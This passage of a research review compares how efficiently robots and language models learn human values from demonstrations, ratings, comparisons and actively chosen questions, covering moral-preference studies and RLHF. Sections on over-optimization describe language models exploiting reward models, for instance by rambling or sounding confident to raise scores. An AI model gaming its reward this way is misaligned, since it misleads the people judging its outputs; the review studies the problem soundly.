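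Ghosal and colleagues analysed only comparisons between opposite settings of one feature. A comparison between settings of two different features, such as very warm and very bright, would give more bits at β = 2, but still fewer than demonstrations when N is 2 or 10.

The table shows bits per observation. At β = 2 and N = 2, a demonstration gives about twice as many bits as a comparison, so it gives more bits per minute only if it takes less than about twice as long. Ghosal and colleagues left time and mental effort out of their calculations.

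### Knowing how reliable each kind is

A robot that chooses between kinds of observation needs an estimate of how reliable the person is at each. Many systems set β, which represents this reliability, to 1 for every kind. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β by giving the person a known set of values to act on and measuring how well the person's answers matched those values.

Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the owner slips and picks path B, worth 5.1 to her, over path A, worth 6.1. Under her true weights, the probability of that answer is 27% if the robot assumes a β of 1, but only 5% if it assumes a β of 3, so the second robot treats her slip as strong evidence against her true weights. A robot that assumes too low a β learns more slowly from good answers, but a few bad ones are less likely to mislead it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend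 guessing low when there is no good estimate.

They also tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned sets of values. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls, while the comparisons were easy. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request, because with the default β it overestimated how reliable the clumsy demonstrations were and requested too many of them.

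So starting with demonstrations is not always best. It worked for Jeon and colleagues with a perfect teacher, but someone who struggles with the controls may teach more through comparisons from the start. Finding out which suits a person also takes observations. For each set of values, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from the person's answers about the other four, a total of 20 demonstrations and 20 comparisons. A robot that had the same user for years could reuse the estimate across many tasks, provided the user's reliability stayed about the same.

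### Ratings or comparisons?

We can use statistics to estimate how much information a comparison loses relative to ratings. Suppose the owner judges the value of each path with a normally distributed error. If she rates two paths, the robot sees how far apart her judgements are, but if she just names the better path, it sees only which judgement was higher.

When two paths are almost equal in value, the robot needs π/2, or about 1.57, comparisons to learn as much about the difference as it would from one pair of ratings. It needs more when the gap is wide. If a person picks the better path 98% of the time, nearly every answer is the same, and the robot needs about 8.4 comparisons.

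However, a pair of ratings takes two answers, and 1.57 comparisons can replace it, so comparisons are slightly more efficient per answer for two close paths. With more paths, ratings become more efficient, because one rating of a path helps the robot compare it with all the others. For n paths of similar value, one rating each is as good as about 1.57 × (n − 1) comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. With ten paths, ten ratings are as good as about 14 comparisons. The owner would also have to look at only ten paths to give the ratings, compared with 28, counting repeats, to make the comparisons.

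All of this assumes that her errors are equally large whether she rates paths or compares them. If seeing two paths side by side makes her errors 20% smaller, one comparison of two close paths gives as much information as the pair of ratings. Comparisons also cancel out shifts in her standards. If she scores generously on Mondays, she rates every path higher that day, and collecting more ratings the same day won't correct it. But her choice between two paths doesn't change if both get the same bonus.

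A comparison doesn't show whether either option is acceptable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the preferred answer from a language model is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be incorrect. Low ratings for all the answers would show that none was acceptable.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a much larger simulated comparison. They used ten environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move, three driving tasks and one in which a robot arm sweeps an object into place. Programs with access to the true rewards generated six kinds of feedback:

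- ratings from 1 to 10;
- comparisons between two clips;
- demonstrations by an expert program;
- corrections, which paired a clip with an expert's better version of it;
- descriptions, which gave a score to a group of similar moments;
- descriptive preferences, which compared two such groups.

For each kind of feedback, Metz and colleagues collected 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups of moments. They fitted a value model to each dataset and used each model to train a new agent.

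With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, with exceptions such as a swimming task in which demonstrations did best. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. Across the environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for this kind of training.

Metz and colleagues then added noise, which made the value models trained on ratings and comparisons much less accurate, though they had been close to the true rewards. Those trained on descriptions lost less accuracy. The models trained on demonstrations had been less accurate to begin with, but noise changed them less, so their disadvantage shrank. The agents' performance did not always follow the accuracy of the value models, and moderate noise sometimes improved performance, especially with corrections. The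 suggested explanation is that noise mostly flips the answers for nearly equal clips, which may make the model learn more from clearer differences.

Even without noise, a value model's correlation with the true rewards predicted the agent's performance poorly. In a task with a simulated humanoid, agents came close to the experts although their value models correlated weakly with the true rewards. In another task, with a four-legged body, the correlation was high but the agents did poorly. Ranking feedback types by the accuracy of their value models could therefore give a different order from ranking them by agent performance.

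Combining all six kinds of observation did not reliably help. Averaging the six value models matched the best single kind for HalfCheetah, a running robot, but did no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. In earlier trials on the running task, most of the better combinations left out corrections, the weakest kind for that task. Adding another kind of observation can therefore make a value model worse if the learner weights a poor source as heavily as a good one.

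### Ten thousand of each is not equal effort

The main results of Metz and colleagues come from large datasets, so they show which kinds of feedback work well when plentiful, not which need the least data. Results differed in a separate test with smaller datasets, where comparisons did relatively well while ratings and descriptions lost more of their performance. But the smaller datasets were sampled from the full ones. The groups of similar moments and the boundaries between ratings still came from all the data, so the test is only weak evidence about a learner that starts with no data.

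Even when the number of observations is equal, different types can contain very different information. A description in these experiments is the average true reward for a narrow group of moments, so it gives the learner the answer almost directly. Most people couldn't put an accurate number on thousands of slightly different leg positions, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. The demonstrations came from programs that had practised for up to two million steps on the true rewards, and each demonstration was the best attempt from several of these programs.

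A person working at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors would take about 11 hours to make 10,000 comparisons, while 10,000 one-minute demonstrations would take 167 hours. Ratings could be quicker than comparisons because the person watches one clip instead of two, but choosing among ten scores may take longer than choosing between two clips.

The noise is also hard to compare across kinds of feedback. One setting controls it for all six, but it changes the scores in ratings and the recorded positions and actions in demonstrations. A person who makes rating errors of a given size might not make the corresponding errors when demonstrating. Metz and colleagues suggest measuring people's errors in experiments and adjusting the simulation to match.

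### Does inverse reinforcement learning save data?

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth inferring values from behaviour when people could judge the results directly. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) explains the case for inference. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator's actions serve some goal. If that assumption is good, a program that uses it should need fewer demonstrations than one that only copies the actions, and should handle new situations slightly better. Abbeel and Ng's grid test supports this, since learning one weight per region took far fewer demonstrations than copying.

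A comment on Shah's post adds that the advantage of inferring values over copying may not disappear with more data. Suppose a person does one task half the time and another the other half, and the program can model only the first. A program that copies the person would attempt the second task half the time and do something senseless. A program that infers values could learn that the first task is worth doing and do only that task.

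A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) takes the opposing view. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system using a value model fitted to people's direct judgements, usually comparisons. The commenter argues that much work on inverse reinforcement learning offers mainly data efficiency, and infers preferences predictably less well than RLHF does. On this view, much of the work matters only if RLHF needs a prohibitive amount of feedback.

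The two views are compatible because Shah compares inverse reinforcement learning with copying, and the comment compares it with RLHF. A method could need fewer demonstrations than copying and still infer values less accurately than one based on asking people directly.

Demonstrations can lead to worse inferences than comparisons when people have false beliefs. *Data for IRL*, a post on LessWrong, warns that inverse reinforcement learning can't recover someone's values if they have false beliefs that the learner doesn't know about. Suppose the owner wrongly thinks that the robot's arm spills coffee whenever it moves fast. She will demonstrate slow paths, and the robot may conclude that she likes slowness. If she instead compares two finished paths, she can see that the arm spilled nothing on either. Ghosal and colleagues likewise argue that mistaken beliefs distort how people plan a demonstration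 but needn't affect how they judge a completed path.

Comparisons have biases too, so direct judgements aren't always the more accurate source. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people who gave too little weight to later rewards. With comparisons, the robot recovered the true values well only over a fairly narrow range of short-sightedness, even when it had an exact model of the bias.

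Comparisons also have an advantage unrelated to the number of observations. Shah points out that people can often judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves, so a system trained on their preferences can surpass them, unlike one that imitates their demonstrations.

How much data efficiency matters depends on who provides the observations. A company can easily afford the few hours of paid work per task that Christiano and colleagues needed. Few people would spend that long teaching a robot to carry their coffee, so a quicker but less accurate method may still be useful at home. A commenter on *Data for IRL* says there is no standard reference on when to use inverse reinforcement learning and when to use comparisons. Both Jeon and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues compared the two directly in grid experiments, but neither group measured accuracy per minute of human time.

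## Experiments with people and the limits set by inconsistent answers

In an early experiment from 2017, Christiano and colleagues did record how much human time they used. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks, such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum, without giving them the true rewards. For each task, people answered 700 questions about which of two short clips was better. At three to five seconds per answer, that comes to between 35 minutes and an hour. For comparison, they trained other robots on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher that never made mistakes.

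With 700 answers, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the true rewards. With 1,400 simulated answers they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned value model also assigned value to behaviour that usually leads to a reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, which learned considerably better from human answers than from simulated ones. People had been instructed to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which proved useful. The true rewards included a similar bonus, but it helped less.

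The researchers also collected 5,500 human answers for each of seven Atari games. On most games, the human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often only as well as 3,300 simulated answers. Possible reasons include mistakes, disagreements between contractors who worked on the same game, and bursts of answers that covered only part of what the program was learning. In Qbert, the program trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than simulated ones. The game gives points for passing cars, which an untrained program rarely does by chance, but people also rewarded progress towards passing one.

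These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results average three or five runs. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers.

### A hundred times the answers, less than ten times the work

Christiano and colleagues used about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time. Akrour's participants compared whole attempts at a task, while Christiano's contractors compared clips of one or two seconds, so each of the contractors' answers took less than a tenth as long. Counting only answers would make the newer method look about a hundred times less efficient, although it was also learning much harder tasks.

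Clip length affects both how many answers are needed and how much human time they take. The robot learned more from each answer about longer clips, but less per frame of video. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true, which kept human time low but required more answers.

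They calculated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns from reducing the number of labels further. These figures are for contractors judging video games, and reducing the number of labels could still save substantial money if the labels came from more expensive experts, such as surgeons.

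Their method chose questions on which several copies of the value model disagreed. In tests with simulated answers, this did worse on some tasks than choosing questions at random. The timing of the questions also mattered. If the simulated teacher answered all of them at the start of training, the model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

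### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

Merker and colleagues tried to learn more from each answer. Their robot starts from demonstrations and uses the variation in features across them to infer which features the teacher neglected. It also queries a language model ten times about whether each object on the table matters to the task. The more often the answer is no, the more firmly the robot holds that object's weight near zero. This produces the corrected prior that outperformed the standard one in simulation.

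Twelve people then taught the coffee-carrying robot under four conditions: with the standard or the corrected prior, and with or without an explanation that named the neglected feature. Each condition had two tasks of ten queries, so each participant answered 80 queries. The starting demonstrations neglected the distance to the laptop in one task and the distance to the person in the other. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

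After ten queries, the prior and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned values by similar amounts. Using both improved them by more than the sum of the separate gains. The combined gain was 5.8 times its standard deviation across participants, compared with 1.4 for the prior alone and 1.6 for the explanation alone. These ratios depend on how consistent the gain was from person to person, so they don't directly measure how much better the robot's paths became.

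Explanations also lowered participants' workload, which averaged about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100 with an explanation, compared with 24.7 with neither aid and 25.1 with only the corrected prior. With explanations, participants found the queries easier to answer and better understood why they were being asked. But they did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

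That complaint matches a problem in the simulations. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the robot with both aids improved quickly and then got slightly worse, because answers about one feature don't teach it how to trade that feature off against the rest. The user study also had one neglected feature per task and stopped after ten queries, so a similar decline might have appeared with more queries.

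The study left out some difficulties of real use. A program gave the starting demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which features were neglected instead of letting it work this out. They also told participants the four objectives and showed them three good paths. The contractors who judged the simulated robots likewise had written instructions, such as to prefer the clip in which the hopping robot moved further to the right. Both experiments measured how well people can pass on values given to them by someone else. When the values are a person's own, researchers have no list of right answers, but they can ask the same question twice and check whether the answers agree.

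### The same two patients on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the features shuffled and the patients sometimes switching sides on the screen. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

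One of the hard cases in the second study was this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose patient A 53% of the time. On average, they departed from their own more frequent answer 13.6% of the time. On the four cases that divided participants most, across both studies, this share ranged from 10% to 14%, although the range given in the paper's abstract is 10–18%. On cases where nearly everyone agreed, the share was 1% or less. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

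These percentages can make people seem more consistent than they are. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, but two of her ten answers chosen at random will differ 36% of the time. Someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would also appear to have a usual answer, and would give it 59% of the time on average.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual one, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in the case above. The best predictor of inconsistency was how close the two patients were in value, according to weights fitted to all of a person's answers. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that people will be least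 consistent when the options are close in value.

To check whether people's values had shifted between sessions, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and measured how often two models chose the same patient. They did the same with simulated answers from a rule that never changed.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
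| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even the fixed rule reached only about 88%, because one session of answers is not enough to determine a model exactly. So more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions might come from too little data. The rest suggests that people changed how they decided, or answered with more noise than the rule. People agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with each other, but this gap probably understates the real difference, because the models compared between people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error than models trained on a single session.

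### How inconsistency caps accuracy

Even a perfect value model mispredicts some answers if a person's choices vary. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time on a test of hard cases, a model that can't predict when she will depart from it will be wrong about 14% of the time at best, so no number of queries will bring its preference error down to 10%.

Inconsistency also makes good and bad models look more alike. If a model predicts the usual answer in a share a of cases, and the person gives that answer a share s of the time, then

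measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time (s = 0.86), a model that always predicts that answer scores 86%, and a model that predicts it on 90% of questions scores 79%. The ten-point difference between the models shrinks to about seven, so researchers need more test answers to detect it.

In the second study, people gave their usual answer an average of 93% of the time across the six repeated cases, which included both easy and hard ones. Models trained on individual participants were 89% accurate. If the six cases were typical of the rest, training on more answers could have raised accuracy by at most about four points.

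Repeating a question can help. If a person's answers are independent and each matches her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three matches it 95% of the time. But this takes three observations for one case. Repetition is also most needed on hard cases, because people answer them least consistently, and these cases reveal the most about the point at which a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

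### Change or noise?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study by the same research group, analysed the answers of 404 people who each judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case.

The researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers. These models' error was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's answers together showed a smaller gap of five points, but only because it predicted stable people less well too. For the unstable group, error also rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. A count of observations that ignores their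 age can therefore overstate how much the learner knows about such people.

Whether a learner should follow a change in someone's answers depends on why it happened. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better evidence of their values, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better evidence. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that researchers can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone, even over several sessions, and also need people's reasons.

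Asking people to explain a moral judgement can change it. In interviews about kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that two participants changed their minds when asked to explain their view on whether a patient's dependents should matter. Others wanted more information and thought it might change their judgement.

### Letting people say they can't decide

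Some inconsistency may come from forcing people to choose. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) searched transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. Each person talked through three comparisons, and 18 of the 20 showed at least one sign. One participant, choosing between 10 more years for a parent and 20 for someone without dependents, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

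A person who is torn between two patients but has to pick one may pick at random, and the learner will treat that pick as a real preference. If she can report that she is undecided, the learner can infer that she has no strong preference. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to her strongly favouring A, strongly favouring B, and being torn. A forced choice then provides 0.67 bits of information on average, because a torn person's answer is a coin flip. Adding a third option that she uses reliably raises this to 1.58 bits.

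In simulations with five features and 40 sets of true weights, Flanigan and Si found that reports of indecision could considerably reduce the number of queries needed, even when the simulated person didn't distinguish between caring about neither option and being torn between them. In most of these tests, though, the learner was given the exact threshold for how close two options had to be before the person became undecided, which it would also have to learn with a real person.

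The contractors who judged the simulated robots already had something similar. They could call two clips a tie, which the system counted as half a vote for each. If they answered "can't tell", the system discarded the comparison.

An extra button won't help with every apparent inconsistency. Someone who wants kidneys shared fairly between two groups may choose a patient from one group today and from the other tomorrow, depending on which group received the last few. If the question describes only the two patients, her answers will look erratic, and asking her more questions of the same kind won't reveal why.

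### When choosing questions stops helping

A learner that chooses its questions based on earlier answers could be misled by inconsistent ones both when it fits its model and when it picks the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. In most tests, each person's values were a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features. The learner asked 5 to 50 questions, and the researchers measured its accuracy on 1,000 new pairs, averaged over 50 simulated people.

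The researchers compared random questions with two active querying methods. The Bayesian method chose questions by mutual information, and the boundary method chose the pair whose answer was most uncertain under its current best model. When people had fixed values, made no mistakes and fitted the learner's assumptions, both methods beat random questions in every test. The researchers then broke these assumptions one at a time.

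| Simulated person | Active querying compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Drops all but the most important of 5 features after 10 questions | Bayesian method ahead again within about 10 questions |
| Drops all but the most important of 10 features after 20 or 30 questions | Similar or worse for the rest of the run |
| Switches to unrelated values, 5 features | Bayesian method ahead within about 20 questions |
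| Switches to unrelated values, 10 features | Similar or worse |
| Decides by if-then rules | Bayesian method slightly better with many features, similar or worse with few |
| Lets the importance of one feature depend on another | Better if there are few such links |
| Uses features the learner can't see | Advantage shrinks as more are missing |
| Errs mostly on close calls | Bayesian method better, even with a lot of noise |
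| Has weights that vary from question to question | No better at almost any noise level |

A change in the person's preferences does the most damage when it comes late, probably because the learner has by then collected 20 or 30 answers to questions chosen to estimate the old weights. The learner would recover eventually, but people use active querying when they can't ask many more questions. Discounting older answers would speed up the recovery, but it wastes good evidence if the person hasn't changed, and the learner usually can't tell whether they have.

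Some of the simulated changes were also larger than any in the kidney studies. Two unrelated sets of weights, drawn as in this simulation, agree on half of all pairs on average, while models of two different participants in the kidney studies agreed on about three-quarters. A switch to unrelated values is therefore a bigger change than replacing one participant with another halfway through the survey. The milder changes, such as dropping features that mattered less, are closer to what *Moral Change or Noise?* observed. When the simulated person kept the four most important features instead of one, both active methods recovered and did better than random questions.

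The difference between the last two rows of the table is also hard to interpret. For errors on close calls, the researchers added random noise to the difference in value between the two options, while for varying weights they added it to the weights, which are then multiplied by the features. Since the features ranged from 1 to 10, the same noise setting disturbs a typical comparison about four times as much when the weights vary. Active querying may have failed with varying weights partly because the noise was larger.

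When the learner's model was wrong, active querying mostly lost its advantage without doing harm. As Park and Collins also found, good questions can't make up for a value model that is too simple.

### A test with 193 people

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) compared questions chosen by an algorithm with random questions on a similar moral problem. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon's online job platform to compare policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. They simulated 25 policies using British data and described each by results such as life-years saved and survival in each age group.

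Their method assumes that the least favourable plausible weights are the true ones. It chooses each question to improve the policy it can then recommend as much as possible under that assumption, rather than to learn as much as possible about the weights. Each worker answered ten questions chosen this way and ten random ones, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. The system then recommended one policy from each set of answers, and the worker said which was better. This made it possible to compare the two sets of questions without knowing the workers' true weights.

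About 20% of the workers had no preference between the two recommendations, in some cases because both recommended the same policy. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 preferred the policy based on the chosen questions and 61 (39%) preferred the one based on random questions. The difference is statistically significant. Johnston and colleagues describe this as outperforming random questions by 21%, which is the 33-person difference divided by 155. The experiment tested only a budget of ten questions, so it doesn't show how many random questions would have done as well as ten chosen ones.

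The result is more encouraging than the simulations, though it doesn't contradict them. The whole survey took workers six and a half minutes on average, which left little time for their values to change. They could also answer that they were indifferent, and did so on 9% of the questions. Their inconsistency might have made the benefit look smaller than it was, because each worker answered the final question only once. If they gave their usual answer 86% of the time, as people did on the hard kidney cases, the observed 61% in favour of the chosen questions would correspond to a true share of about 65%.

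## Preference data for language models

Asking ten questions can be enough to recommend a policy for critical-care beds, because a few numbers describe each policy. A language model's answers differ in far more ways, and developers may train on hundreds of thousands of labeled comparisons. Most studies of how to use fewer labels therefore simulate the human labeler, usually with a large reward model.

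### From comparisons to a trained model

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe the standard procedure, which has two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model is usually a language model too, altered to produce a single score instead of the next word. In the second stage, they train the original language model to write responses that score highly, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started:

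objective = average score − λ × K

K is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate K, developers divide each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the original, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the trained model's responses. If the model now always gives a response that it used to give one time in a thousand, K is ln(1,000), or about 6.9.

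Two common shortcuts are best-of-N sampling and direct preference optimization (DPO). In best-of-N sampling, an unchanged language model writes N responses, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Picking the best of 150 corresponds to a K of about 4. DPO adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Over-optimization

The penalty matters because a reward model is only an estimate of what people value. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may score any long answer highly, and the language model will learn to ramble. Past some point, more training raises the score but lowers the true value of the responses, which researchers call over-optimization.

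In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. A reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people and defined the true value. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. With best-of-N sampling, the true gain followed

true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √K

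Here α sets how fast the responses improve at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain peaks at 1 when K is 4 and falls to zero when K is 16. With a better reward model that has half the β, the gain would peak at 2 when K is 16.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised true value and reduced over-optimization, but no simple formula described the improvement well. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

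Over-optimization still occurs with newer models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. A larger reference judge rated one of the writers 803 at its peak, but 501 later in the same training run. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of test pairs than judges that answered at once, but writers trained with the reasoning judges had a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a smaller follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive.

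New comparisons can correct a reward model where the language model has begun to exploit it. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank over successive rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining, but that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team took this much further, updating its models after every 64 comparisons. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four procedures:

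| Procedure | Source of the responses | Training | Pair sent to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Latest model | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | Current model | Small update after every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Information-directed | Current model | Small update after every 64 labels | The two of 16 responses with the most uncertain comparison |

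The language model was a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as coding, writing and science, and each received one label. The simulated teacher was a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Its choices were noisy and followed the Bradley-Terry model.

To measure uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which gives its own score. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and for each pair, every network predicts the probability that the teacher will prefer the first response. The algorithm sends the teacher the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. In the coffee-carrying example with two kinds of owner, this rule ranks the questions in the same order as mutual information. "Upright but high, or low but tilted?" has a variance of 0.20, because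 the predictions are 95% and 5%. "Path A or path B?" has a variance of 0.07, and a question about two identical paths has a variance of zero.

One prompt was a request to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", where the teacher chooses between answers that differ in meaning.

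Updating a model this often can be unstable, and earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Training normally makes a response more or less likely according to a score, which is the predicted probability that it beats its rival, minus one half. A response with a 70% chance of winning scores +0.2, and its rival scores −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both scores. This prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

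They then had each trained model and the starting model answer 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the teacher's average probability of preferring the trained model's response to the starting model's. The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline procedure reached with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in data efficiency. They report that earlier methods had achieved twofold to fivefold gains.

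### What the tenfold gain includes

Part of this tenfold gain comes from learning online rather than from choosing pairs by uncertainty. The offline procedure compares only responses from the starting model, so its later labels are about responses that a better model would rarely write. The ordinary online procedure avoids this problem, and it did much better than the offline one while still choosing pairs at random.

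The online procedures also train the language model more per label. They update it on eight ordered pairs of responses for every label, half of them for prompts that have no label, and many of these pairs contrast the highest-scoring responses with the lowest. The offline procedure uses two ordered pairs per label, made from two random responses. Extra training doesn't count as extra observations, but an offline procedure with as much training per label might have needed fewer than 200,000 labels.

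A bigger limitation is that the same simulated teacher supplied the labels and judged the results. If it overrates confident answers, the language model will learn to sound confident, and this will raise the win rate. A faster learner would also learn the teacher's mistakes faster. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic split its human comparisons in half in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), fitted a reward model to each half, trained a language model against one and evaluated it with the other. This exposes errors that come from a particular sample of comparisons, but not a bias that all the raters share.

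A different judge can change the size of an improvement. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, also use an ensemble, but to decide which prompts need the teacher at all. Where its members disagree about the best response, the teacher provides the label, and elsewhere the ensemble does. Judged by the teacher, their method was ahead of its rivals on both of the smaller language models they tested. They also used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a separate language model compares answers, with a correction for length:

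| Language model | AERO | Closest earlier method (SEA) | Online DPO, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 11.7% with 27,300 labels | 11.5% with 45,300 | 8.8% with 64,000 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 15.3% with 31,500 | 14.2% with 45,300 | 12.9% with 64,000 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.4% with 18,300 | 44.4% with 27,300 | 40.5% with 38,400 |

On the two Llama models, AERO reached about the same win rate as SEA with 33–40% fewer labels. All three methods learn online, so the last column is a better measure of what selecting pairs adds than the comparison with DeepMind's offline baseline. AERO did better than random pairs with less than half the labels. It also used no human labels, and its teacher never made random mistakes.

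### Which pairs are worth labelling

Other studies have found little or no benefit from selecting pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts with the most unpredictable responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in value. With language models of up to seven billion parameters, the method raised win rates little or not at all compared with random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. It made training more stable for one fragile small model. With a weak judge, win rates could pass 90% while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so a method might reach a target win rate with few labels and still produce a worse assistant.

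Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which didn't use an ensemble. But ensembles don't always help, and Christiano and colleagues found no benefit from them on some robot tasks. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that in 2022 Gleave and Irving found ensemble-based selection no better than random sampling for language reward models.

The results of Melikidze and colleagues suggest one reason for the disagreement. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, used various methods to choose one pair, and had a large language model judge it. They used the resulting datasets to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

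| Pairs chosen | Fine-tuned language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large model's response over a small one's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for fine-tuning, but about as good or slightly better for training a reward model. Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality worked well for both. Two methods that select such pairs produced better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the results of training on the full dataset.

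The method in the last row used no labels. It assumed that a model with 32 billion parameters always gives a better response than one with 0.6 billion, and it produced the best fine-tuning results of the four. Much of that lead came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and the lead shrank with other training methods. Even so, a language model can evidently improve a lot from pairs that contain hardly any new information about what people value. So a model that needs far fewer labels to do well on such benchmarks hasn't necessarily learned anyone's values from less evidence.

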